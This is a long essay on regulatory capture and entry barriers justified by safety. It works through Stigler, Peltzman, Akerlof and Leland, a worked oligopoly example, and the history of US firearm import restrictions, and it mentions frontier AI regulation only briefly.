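# Regulatory capture and safety-justified entry barriers: firearms, pharmaceuticals and frontier AI

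## Licences, dual-use goods and the meaning of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is written or applied to favour the interests of the regulated industry over the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying railways, trucking and airlines. It is harder to apply to goods that are both useful and dangerous, such as guns, medicines and the most capable AI models, because a rule that shuts out a competitor may also save lives.

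In 1958 US Senator John F. Kennedy proposed to bar imports of surplus military rifles. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argued for the bill on economic grounds alone and named five gunmakers in Massachusetts, his own state, that it would help. The criminal-justice scholar William Vizzard (1999), in *The Gun Control Act of 1968*, calls the bill "clearly protectionist". Ten years later, after a series of assassinations, Congress restricted many of the same imports in the Gun Control Act, this time to fight crime. Domestic gunmakers stood to gain both times. Fighting crime may have been a cover for protecting them, or the cheap rifles may have been dangerous and the benefit to gunmakers incidental. To choose between these explanations, one needs to know what a licence or an import ban is for, and what would count as evidence that an industry had shaped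 it to serve its own interests.

### Why governments license

One reason for licensing is that a sale can suit both buyer and seller but harm a third party, as when a dealer sells a pistol to a robber. Courts can make sellers pay afterwards, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when nobody can trace the injury to the sale or when the damage exceeds the seller's assets. Licensing applies before the sale, by restricting who may sell.

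The other reason is that buyers often cannot judge what they are buying. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) used a model of used cars to show that this can stop trade altogether. In the model, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows x. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth no more than p to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 times p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because it drives out the better cars that remain. Nobody buys at any price, and the gain from trade, which averages half a unit of value per car, is lost.

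Akerlof named several institutions that repair such markets: guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. Most of these are private, and some favour firms already in the market (incumbents) over firms trying to enter it (entrants), which have no reputation yet. Akerlof himself warned that the private remedies can produce "concentrations of power".

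The argument shows only that licensing could help, which is not enough to justify it. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled competitive markets in which buyers cannot see quality, and found that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off. A standard removes the worst goods, but also the cheap version that some buyers would have knowingly chosen. Metzger concluded that a lemons problem is not enough by itself to justify a standard or an occupational licence.

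Akerlof's model fits medicines well because a patient cannot judge a tablet by looking at it, and recovering after taking it does not show that it worked, since the patient might have recovered anyway. The model fits guns poorly because a buyer can learn much about a rifle by firing it. The case for licensing gun dealers rests almost wholly on the risk that their customers will shoot other people.

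### Four instruments, and two senses of "dual-use"

People use "licensing" for at least four different things. In the strict sense, a licence is the permission a firm needs to carry on an activity. A US gun dealer needs a federal firearms licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and can then sell ordinary guns of any make. Product approval applies to the product instead of the firm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must accept evidence about a new drug before the company may market it, and the company must repeat the process for its next drug. A transaction permit covers a single deal, as when a government approves one export shipment or the ATF approves the transfer of one registered machine gun. A disclosure rule lets a firm sell as long as it publishes certain facts, such as a drug's known side effects.

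Transaction permits, licences or approvals, and disclosure rules affect new entrants differently. The cost of transaction permits grows with the number of deals, so a small seller pays little in total. A firm pays for a licence or an approval before its first sale, whatever its later volume, and a refusal can end the business. Disclosure usually costs the least, but not always, because a firm may have to run expensive tests to find out what it must publish.

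The right regulatory instrument for a good depends on how the good does harm. In export-control law, a "dual-use" item is a civilian item that also has military uses, like a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or for missiles. Debates about technology often use the term more loosely, for any good with legitimate uses that can also do serious harm. Guns and medicines are dual-use in the looser sense but mostly not in the legal one, because an army rifle is designed as a weapon and an ordinary painkiller has no use as one. A gun usually does harm by working as designed for someone who misuses it, so laboratory tests reveal little about the danger and the law has to attend to sellers and buyers. A medicine can injure a patient who takes it as prescribed, and a clinical trial can detect that. Opioids pose both risks, and so may a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the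 highest capability of its time), which can fail an honest user or help a malicious one.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

People were suspicious of regulators long before George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) turned that suspicion into the general proposition that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run for its own benefit. Later writers called this "regulatory capture", a phrase that Stigler's article never uses, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

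The argument starts from the state's power to coerce, the one resource it does not share with its citizens. An industry can ask the state to use that power to give it a subsidy, keep new rivals out, hold back substitutes for its product (butter producers would like margarine suppressed) or fix prices. Cash, which looks the most attractive of these, draws in newcomers who share it until little is left for anyone, unless the state also restricts entry. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Economists use "rent" to mean profit that exists because rivals are kept out, and "entry barrier" to mean a cost or prohibition that entrants must overcome and that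 incumbents escape or bear more easily.

Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler argued that voters tolerate such barriers because each voter loses too little to make them worth learning about, while the industry gains enough to give a political party votes and money in return.

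The statistical evidence in the article is weaker than its fame would suggest. Stigler tested whether states licensed eleven occupations, from physicians to embalmers, sooner where their members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities, which should make them stronger politically. Nine of the twenty-two estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, and Stigler conceded that the results "are not robust". Even a clear result would not have shown whether licensing benefited the public, because physicians may have won licensing by being organised and patients may still have been safer for it.

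Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from regulation, which later users of the theory tend to forget. Small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them, so regulation that protects an industry from newcomers need not favour its biggest members. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Legal procedure also takes time and money, and outsiders get a hearing. When a railway wants to close a loss-making line, for example, the towns along it object.

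Reviewers have both respected and doubted the theory from early on. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both its theory and its evidence. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses in Stigler's article and gives his sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

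### Why no group gets everything

Sam Peltzman's 1976 article *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* dealt with an awkward fact for Stigler, that regulated industries seldom enjoy the profits of a perfect monopoly. Peltzman put the politician at the centre. Imagine one who can set the price p in some market and wants as much political support, M, as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit, π, because the industry rewards its friends, and falls as p rises, because consumers resent paying more. The politician raises the price until the two effects cancel:

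(support gained per dollar of profit) × (profit gained per dollar of price) = (support lost per dollar of price)

The monopoly price is the one that maximises profit, so the last small increase towards it adds almost no profit. That increase still loses votes, so the politician sets a lower price. The result usually lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price. It would reach the monopoly price only if consumers did not react, and would stay at the competitive price only if profits brought the politician no support.

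Peltzman wrote about prices, but his reasoning also applies to safety rules. A legislator who faces frightened voters, established manufacturers and angry hunters will look for a bill that offers something to each. One should therefore expect a safety statute to include a clause that favours industry, even when its safety aim is serious.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle reached a similar conclusion through practical experience. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations, and expected to save the country money by teaching regulators some economics. Many of the regulators already knew it. More surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that the economists would get rid of them.

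*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, profit from them because their legal competitors are closed that day. The two groups need not meet or even approve of each other. Politicians can give the Baptists' moral reasons while serving both groups, and officials like the law because it is simple to administer. Partly for this reason, governments often choose a uniform rule over a cheaper and more flexible one, since a uniform rule gives officials fewer chances to make a visible mistake. A rule that both groups support is hard to repeal.

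Yandle returned to the idea in 1999, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and described it as a "perhaps novel but crude theory". It is a good guide to where support for a rule comes from, but not to whether the Baptists are right. Finding that gunmakers backed an import ban, for example, identifies a bootlegger but doesn't establish whether the imported guns were killing people.

### What it takes to prove capture

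Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects by looking at who gained from it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think this habit has done a great deal of damage. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find them.

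Carpenter and Moss give the example of the US standard for cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped pressing for changes to the standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also persist because of inertia, because American institutions can block a change at many points, or because the public likes it.

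Their own definition requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that it do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should accordingly supply:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
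- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases, but even there they find proof of the industry's action and intent elusive. They admit that their standard may miss real capture, and accept the risk because they believe false accusations are much more common. That trade-off may not be right everywhere. Firms rarely write down that they want a safety rule in order to hurt a competitor, so a standard that relies on documented intent is most likely to miss capture by firms that are discreet about their motives.

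The public-interest step is also difficult. Carpenter, writing in *ProMarket*, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency drifts from its statute, but not when the industry shaped the statute itself. Legislatures mostly made the rules in Stigler's classic cases, truck weight limits and occupational licences.

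Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced a rule's benefit, but the rule still does more good than harm. A rule that officials adopted purely to please an industry may therefore be only a case of weak capture, if it also protects people enough to do more good than harm, so proof of a bad motive does not by itself justify repeal.

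Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them, and Carpenter and Moss hold that most of the recent alarm concerns loosening. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that most commentators in the AI debate still mean only Stigler's kind, in which incumbents support strict rules to block newcomers. Carpenter and Moss say that the old account of incumbents building barriers now fits the facts less well, partly because regulators devoted to a single industry are much less common. Drugs and guns look like partial exceptions, since the FDA and the ATF deal with the same companies year after year.

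### Barriers without capture

A rule can keep new firms out of a market even if no firm asked for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that rules which do good on balance can still weaken competition. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Licences are also partly meant to keep some firms out, since a requirement that every would-be dealer or drug maker could meet would protect nobody.

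The existence of a barrier, and even a measured loss of small firms, is weak evidence of capture. A barrier higher than the danger requires is better evidence. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas argued along these lines when they described US workplace-safety and environmental rules as "predation" against small firms and firms in the South. They rejected the defence that the uneven burden was an innocent by-product, and argued that enforcement made it worse than necessary. Carpenter and Moss are unpersuaded, reasonably by their own standard, since an avoidable burden on small firms could come from a clumsy agency as easily as from a scheming industry. But an avoidable burden still narrows the search to the clause or enforcement practice that safety cannot explain, and to whoever asked for it.

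Kennedy's 1958 bill had a documented protectionist motive, but Congress barred only the re-import of military arms that the United States had exported. The Act of 1968 restricted imports more broadly, for a public reason that many people sincerely held. Calling its import rules captured would require evidence that domestic gunmakers pushed for them and that the rules went further than the danger from foreign guns could justify.

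## How a safety requirement can raise incumbents' profits

Kennedy's import bill applied only to rifles from abroad, so the gunmakers who stood to gain from it would have paid nothing to comply. Most safety rules apply to every firm in the market, so incumbents must also pay for tests, records and inspections. A firm may still welcome such a rule if its competitors have to pay more.

### Raising rivals' costs

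Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm cuts its price to drive competitors out and hopes to recover its losses later. Predatory pricing is expensive because the dominant firm sells the most and so loses the most while it waits. If the firm raises its competitors' costs instead, they cut their output and the price rises immediately, even if none of them goes out of business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude competitors while being "virtually costless to the predator". Another is a mining case in which, according to the economist Oliver Williamson, an industry-wide wage contract hurt small firms, which relied on labour, more than dominant firms, which had invested in machines.

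Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. A rule benefits the dominant firm if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. The size of the price rise follows from how sellers and buyers respond:

price rise = (rise in small firms' marginal cost) × s / (s + d)

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. If the price rose by a dollar, s is how many more units the small firms would supply, and d is how many fewer units buyers would purchase. When s equals d, a rule that adds $4 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $2.

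Many compliance costs, such as the cost of a test laboratory or an application, do not depend on how much a firm produces. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A higher fixed cost gives a firm that stays in business no reason to produce less. It raises the price only if it makes some firms leave the market or discourages others from entering.

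### A worked example

Suppose nine firms sell an identical product. If they sell Q units in total, the price is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make, and each firm has a fixed cost of 64 a year. Each firm chooses its output while taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With n firms, each sells 80/(n + 1) units and earns (80/(n + 1))² before its fixed cost. Nine firms therefore sell 8 units each at a price of 28 and earn 64 each, which exactly covers the fixed cost. A tenth firm would lose money, so no other firm enters.

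The government then introduces a safety rule. Four of the firms belong to large companies that already run test laboratories, so complying costs each of them 20 a year. The other five are small companies that would each have to build laboratories, at a cost of 192 a year. A small firm that stayed in the market alongside the four large ones would earn about 178 and owe 256 in total, so all five leave.

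| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | 4 |
| Price | 28 | 36 |
| Units sold | 72 | 64 |
| Net profit of each large firm | 0 | 172 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,592 | 2,048 |
| Total surplus | 2,592 | 2,736 |

Each large firm now sells 16 units and earns 256 before paying its fixed cost of 64 and the compliance cost of 20. After paying both, it is 172 better off than it was without the rule. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, falls by 544. The large firms gain the same amount whether or not they lobbied for the rule.

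### Why fewer firms can mean a larger total surplus

Total surplus, the sum of firms' profits and consumer surplus, rises by 144 in the example. The exit of five firms saves 320 in fixed costs, but the remaining firms spend 80 on compliance, and buyers go without 8 units that were worth a total of 96 more to them than they cost to make.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why a market can have too many firms. When the ninth firm enters this market, it sells 8 units, but the other eight cut their combined output by about 7.1 in response. Society pays another 64 in fixed costs and gets less than one extra unit, worth about 7.5 more than it costs to make. The firm enters anyway because it earns as much on a sale taken from a competitor as on a new one. Mankiw and Whinston call this the business-stealing effect. Their formula for a market of this type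 puts the best number of firms at about 3.6, while free entry produces nine.

They conclude that in such a market a government could improve welfare by charging a licence fee, and that removing an artificial restriction on entry might reduce it. This contradicts Salop and Scheffman's claim that a strategy which raises costs and prices without raising demand must lower total welfare. The two papers differ in how they assume firms behave. Salop and Scheffman assume that small firms take the price as given. Mankiw and Whinston find that when every firm in the market does so, free entry brings in the right number of firms. Too many enter when firms have some power over price and must pay a fixed cost to enter.

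So a fall in the number of firms doesn't prove that society has lost, even when the survivors' profits rise. But the gain of 144 is fragile, and it goes to firms, not to the consumers the requirement may have been meant to protect. Total surplus counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar for buyers, so it rises here even though buyers are worse off.

The gain also depends on whether the departing firms can stop paying their fixed costs, for instance by ending a lease. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency*, which extends Mankiw and Whinston's model to markets where demand can fall, likewise finds that forcing firms out can raise welfare when they can recover some of those costs. If the five small firms had spent the money on equipment that nobody else would buy, the saving of 320 would be lost and total surplus would fall to 2,416. The small firms would still leave, because the 178 that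 one of them could earn would not cover even the compliance cost.

Products are seldom identical, either. A new firm with a different product benefits buyers by more than it can charge them. Mankiw and Whinston show that this extra benefit can outweigh business stealing, in which case free entry brings in too few firms. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) finds that entry is always too low when a newcomer leads existing firms to produce more.

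The loss from free entry depends heavily on how much consumers value variety. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999), a study of 135 US radio markets, estimates the loss at 40 percent of industry revenue, but this excludes the benefit to listeners. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents per hour of listening to reach them. If listeners valued additional programming at more than three times that amount, free entry would have produced the right number of stations. Listeners don't pay for radio, so there is no direct market evidence of whether they valued it that highly.

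### Adding safety and innovation to the example

The worked example leaves out any safety benefit from the rule. If buyers notice that the product has become safer and value each unit at 10 more, the four firms sell 72 units at a price of 38. Consumer surplus returns to its original 2,592, so buyers have lost nothing, and each firm makes 240, even more than before. High profits after a safety rule are therefore poor evidence that the rule harmed consumers. When the people at risk are bystanders, as with guns, demand does not reflect the benefit, and one has to count the injuries avoided separately.

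Lost innovation can cancel the apparent benefit of having fewer firms. Suppose one of the five small firms would have found a method that cut everyone's unit cost by a tenth, from 20 to 18. With nine firms and the new method, total surplus would have been about 2,752, slightly more than the 2,736 that the rule produced. Regulators cannot observe inventions that nobody made, so they can easily overlook or exaggerate this loss.

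### When a minimum standard helps buyers

Akerlof's used-car example can illustrate how a minimum standard improves a market. Quality ranges from 0 to 2, and a buyer values a car at 1.5 times its worth to its owner. Suppose a regulator bans the sale of cars below 0.5. The cars on offer at a price p then range from 0.5 to p, so their average quality is (0.5 + p)/2. When p is 1.5, buyers value the average car at exactly its price, and half of all cars are sold, whereas none were sold before the ban.

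Raising the minimum to two-thirds increases the price to 2 and brings even the best car to market. The gain from trade is then about 0.44 per car, out of a possible 0.5. Any further increase only removes cars that buyers would have wanted. The gain drops to about 0.38 at a minimum of 1 and about 0.22 at 1.5.

Hayne Leland worked out the general case in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979). In his model, better practitioners have better-paid alternatives, so they stay out of a market that pays everyone the price of average quality. A minimum standard raises the average, so buyers will pay more and better practitioners come in, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains in its summary. The standard also excludes some practitioners whose services were worth having. If buyers cannot judge quality at all, a low standard always helps in Leland's model, but a higher one may not. Standards do most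 good where buyers care a great deal about quality, demand responds little to price, and quality is cheap to provide. Medicine clearly meets only the first two conditions.

Some of Leland's conclusions depend on his assumption that better practitioners give up more by practising. Metzger assumed instead that they give up less, and found that licensing was no longer always desirable and that quality was not generally too low. Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. Certification shows buyers who has met a standard but lets everyone else keep selling.

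### Why a profession sets its own standard too high

Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the car example, when the minimum is two-thirds, the owner of the best car receives 2 for something worth 2 to him and gains nothing. With the minimum at 1 the price is 2.25, and at 1.5 it is about 2.63. Raising the minimum increases his gain, because buyers pay for average quality and his car is certain to pass, even though the total gain shrinks.

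In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) model a politician who cares about both public welfare and contributions from professional associations. An association supports a higher training requirement until the increase in its members' pay no longer covers their cost of meeting it. Society should stop when the benefit to consumers no longer covers the average worker's cost. The politician sets the requirement too high if members can meet it more cheaply than others, correctly if the costs are equal, and too low if members' costs are higher. Carollo and colleagues expect that requirements will usually be too high, partly because most licensing laws exempt at least some existing practitioners from new requirements (grandfathering).

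This result depends on unequal costs, as Salop and Scheffman's does, but here licensing can benefit the public and still be too strict. An association gains both from keeping competitors out and from training that consumers value, because each raises its members' pay. Even a politician who cared only about contributions would license an occupation more strictly if training improved the service.

The historical record that Carollo and colleagues assembled, covering more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, supports both motives. States licensed occupations more often, and earlier, where a mistake could seriously harm a customer. They also became more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration increased competition in it. In nine major occupations, the chance that a state would regulate rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of when a state professional association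 was founded. That timing is better evidence of industry influence than Stigler's comparison of occupations by size and location, although an association may form because its members already expect a law.

### What licensing does to prices and quality

Occupational licences apply to people rather than firms or products, but economists have studied them far more closely than most entry barriers because American states set different requirements for the same work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used transactions from a large online platform for home improvement. Stricter state requirements were associated with less competition and higher prices, but with no increase in demand or customer satisfaction. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a platform-verified licence, and some evidence suggested they treated the two as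 substitutes. Licensing is less useful where buyers can already learn about quality in another way.

Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, studied 15 million US establishments and 38 occupations. Counties had fewer establishments per person where licensing applied. Licensed industries had less self-employment and more employees per establishment, a pattern similar to the one in the worked example. Consumer ratings were generally no higher and sometimes lower.

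Customer ratings are a weak measure of safety, because a customer can be delighted with an electrician whose wiring starts a fire five years later. For dangerous goods, studies that use health outcomes are more informative. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research, lists a study by the economist Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle that found no effect of dental licensing on dental health. Another, by Kleiner and three co-authors, found no effect of nurse practitioners' licensing rules on deaths or malpractice suits. The table also lists a positive effect of licensing real-estate brokers, measured by consumer complaints. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its selection of studies deserves some caution, but the two health findings come from papers in the *Journal of Law and Economics*.

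These results mostly come from comparing strict requirements with less strict ones, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry. Basic training could bring a large benefit even if extra training brings none. The evidence therefore fits Leland's prediction that standards tend to be too high better than it fits the view that licensing is useless.

The two effects are hard to separate in the case of American doctors. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the US population grew by 50 percent between 1980 and 2025, and the number of people over 80 nearly tripled. First-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent, although there were 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD,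 a group of mostly rich countries. Conversable Economist says these figures are consistent with restricting supply to keep doctors' pay high. I agree, but the figures do not show who kept the number of places down or how many of the rejected applicants would have made good doctors.

### When incumbents gain little or nothing

The four large firms in the worked example gain so much because only they can comply cheaply. If the rule had cost all nine firms 20 each, seven would have stayed, at a price of 30, and each would have made 16 instead of 172. Even that profit would remain only because an eighth firm would lose about 5. The outcome is the same if the small firms face the original cost of 192 but other large companies with their own laboratories can enter for 20. Three of them would join the market and compete most of the profit away. Entry takes time, so the incumbents might still earn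 high profits for some years first.

Small firms may also find a cheaper way to comply, such as sharing a laboratory or hiring an outside one. A small firm that can comply for less than about 114 can survive next to the four large ones. The incumbents' profit therefore depends on details such as whether the regulator accepts tests from an independent laboratory.

Firms can have an incentive to support a rule even when it costs them all the same amount. Salop and Scheffman point out that such a rule can raise every firm's profits if other barriers already protect the industry. This requires that the rule raise marginal cost by more than average cost, and that buyers respond little to price. Price can then rise by more than average cost does, and no new firms enter to push it back down.

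The strategy also fails if buyers can switch easily to a product that the rule does not cover, such as an import or a second-hand good. In that case, d in Salop and Scheffman's condition is very large and the price hardly moves. The dominant firm has raised its competitors' costs, but it can charge little more and must still pay its own compliance costs.

A rule can also cost incumbents more than entrants. If the government exempted small firms from the rule in the example, each large firm would lose 20 a year while small firms broke even, and new small firms would gradually replace the large ones. Large firms would then have good reason to oppose the rule, however much it improved safety.

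## Import tests: how US gun law treated foreign firearms

Since the Gun Control Act of 1968, a pistol made in Austria can be sold in the United States only if federal officials accept that it suits a sporting use, such as hunting or target shooting. An identical pistol made in the state of Georgia needs no such finding. The large firms in the worked example gained from a safety rule even though each paid 20 a year to comply with it, whereas domestic gunmakers pay nothing for a test that applies only to imports.

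The Act bans all firearm imports, with exceptions. The main exception, quoted in ATF's *Importing Dual-Use Frames, Receivers, or Barrels* (2026), admits a gun that is "generally recognized as particularly suitable for or readily adaptable to sporting purposes". This exception excludes military surplus and the machine guns and other weapons covered by the National Firearms Act of 1934. Under the 1968 rules, a surplus army rifle therefore did not qualify, even if it would have made a good deer rifle.

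A government can have good safety reasons to treat foreign goods more strictly than domestic ones. Its inspectors cannot easily visit a foreign factory, and an injured customer may be unable to sue the owner. Neither reason supports the sporting test, which concerns a gun's design. Officials can examine the design of an American gun as easily as that of a foreign one.

The test applies only to guns made abroad, whichever company makes them. A foreign firm can avoid it by building an American factory, and a new American firm can start making the guns it bars. Existing American gunmakers therefore gain only until these competitors start production. If American factories replace the barred guns with equally dangerous ones at a similar price, the test moves production to the United States but saves few lives.

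Congress had already treated foreign guns differently in the Act of 1934, which taxed machine guns and other "gangster" weapons. Importers could bring in such a weapon only if it was unique or "of a type which cannot be obtained within the United States". Safety cannot explain that condition, since a foreign machine gun is equally dangerous whether or not an American equivalent exists. The economist Joseph Newhard (2015), in *‘Bootleggers’ and Gun Control*, calls the condition the first major protectionist measure for US gunmakers. He found no discussion of it in the 166 pages of hearings, so they don't show who wanted it.

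### Surplus rifles and Kennedy's bill

Foreign guns became a serious commercial threat in the 1950s, when dealers began importing large numbers of rifles left over from the Second World War. According to Vizzard, the great majority of imported firearms at the time of Kennedy's bill were military surplus. Newhard quotes a November 1963 *New York Times* report that surplus rifles sold for far less than commercially made guns and had hurt American manufacturers' sales of sporting rifles. Neither Vizzard nor Newhard says how many sales the manufacturers lost.

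Senator Kennedy's 1958 bill, S. 3714, would have stopped this trade. (Newhard calls it S-1592, which is the number of a 1965 bill.) The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was not persuaded, and suggested that gunmakers hurt by imports apply to the Tariff Commission, which handled such complaints. Congress passed only the narrow ban on reimporting American military arms, so the industry gained very little from its openly economic argument.

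### Senator Dodd's bills

The next attempt combined import limits with a plan to fight crime. Thomas Dodd was a senator from Connecticut, home to Colt, Winchester, Remington and several other gunmakers. In 1961 he became chairman of the Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency and had its staff study guns sold by mail. His first bill, in 1963, required anyone ordering a handgun by mail to swear that they were over eighteen and legally entitled to own it. It also restricted imports of military surplus.

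Gunmakers took part in the drafting. Newhard quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of November 1963 that seven large manufacturers were "known to have cooperated" with Dodd's subcommittee on the bill. A vice president of Browning Arms told the paper that the bill was good. Vizzard confirms that the industry and the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main organisation of gun owners, supported the bill, and adds that the Treasury Department contributed to it.

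Importers saw the crime argument as a pretext. Richard Winter, a vice president of the importer International Armament, told the *Washington Post* in 1965 that domestic gunmakers had been trying for eight years to put surplus importers out of business. He denied any connection between surplus guns and crime rates, and said his company paid less for liability insurance than American gunmakers did because armies had already tested its rifles. Winter had an interest in saying so, but his dates fit, since eight years earlier was 1957, the year before Kennedy's bill.

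The case for a safety law became much stronger in November 1963, when Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy with an Italian surplus rifle he had bought by mail for $12.78. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Kennedy's own bill would have kept that rifle out of the country. Dodd extended his mail-order rules to rifles and shotguns. In March 1965 he introduced a stricter bill at the request of Lyndon Johnson's administration, which had drafted most of it. The administration also wrote the even stricter bills that followed.

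The NRA's leaders had been willing to compromise, but many members were not, and their anger pushed the leaders into opposition. But on the first day of the 1968 hearings, Dodd announced that several manufacturers supported his legislation, which Vizzard calls a major break with the NRA.

Even so, the bill was stuck until the assassinations of 1968. The Senate Judiciary Committee was evenly split between Dodd's bill and a milder one from Senator Roman Hruska of Nebraska. Hruska's committee lawyer told Vizzard that two proxy votes moved to Dodd's side after the murder of Martin Luther King. The House passed the resulting crime bill the day after a gunman shot Robert Kennedy, and in October Congress replaced the bill's main gun provisions with the broader Gun Control Act.

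### Protection or crime control?

Newhard concludes that the import rules helped domestic manufacturers "both in intention and practice", with public safety as the excuse. The evidence makes his conclusion easier to accept for the ban on military surplus than for the sporting test.

The surplus ban fits Newhard's reading well. Kennedy had proposed it to help gunmakers, seven manufacturers reportedly worked on the bill that revived it, and the ban removed the product that was taking their customers. It also went further than the crime argument required, since it covered surplus rifles that were suitable for hunting. The Act put no limit on cheap domestic guns, which weakens the defense supporters could make, that a $12.78 rifle was dangerous because a teenager or a poor man could afford it. An American rifle at the same price would have been just as dangerous.

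The sporting test lets in good foreign hunting rifles and shotguns, which a Connecticut gunmaker looking for protection would have wanted to keep out because they compete directly with its own. The test falls mainly on small, cheap pistols. It also seems to have come later than the manufacturers' reported work on the bill. Dodd's 1963 bill restricted surplus arms, whereas a *Washington Post* article of November 1966 described the version then before Congress as also barring "foreign-made, non-sporting handguns". By then the administration was doing most of the drafting.

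Vizzard examined a related charge, that the NRA was a front for the gunmakers, and found little support for it. He points out that the NRA consistently opposed Dodd's bill, even though the bill's import limits would have benefited American manufacturers. This is good evidence that the NRA did not take orders from the industry. It is weak evidence that the NRA objected to import limits, because the NRA supported Hruska's alternative, which Vizzard describes as essentially Dodd's original bill, including its surplus restrictions. Limits on foreign surplus were apparently the only part of the programme that almost nobody except importers opposed.

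The assassinations explain why Congress acted in 1968, but not why it wrote a product test only for foreign guns. American gunmakers may have pressed for it. Alternatively, gun owners and rural senators may have been strong enough to block controls on domestic guns, while foreign manufacturers had no voters in the United States. This second explanation does not require any lobbying by manufacturers, and it fits Peltzman's theory that politicians take most from the group that cannot retaliate. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether American gunmakers resisted a similar test for their own pistols, which neither Newhard nor Vizzard reports.

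By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the surplus ban has documented industry action behind it and clearly benefited the industry. Whether that action caused Congress to adopt the ban is less certain, because the same request had failed in 1958 and President Kennedy had since been killed with a surplus rifle. There is little evidence that the industry even sought the sporting test.

### What happened to cheap handguns

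By 1968 the import trade included many cheap handguns as well as army rifles, and the prospect of a ban made it grow faster. Importers brought in 619,000 handguns in the first six months of the year, up from 354,000 in the same months of 1967. Newhard's press figures for all firearms are inconsistent, giving 1967 imports as 1.2 million in one place and 3 million in another. After Johnson signed the Act, importers rushed to apply for licences before it took effect in December, but the State Department approved none of these applications.

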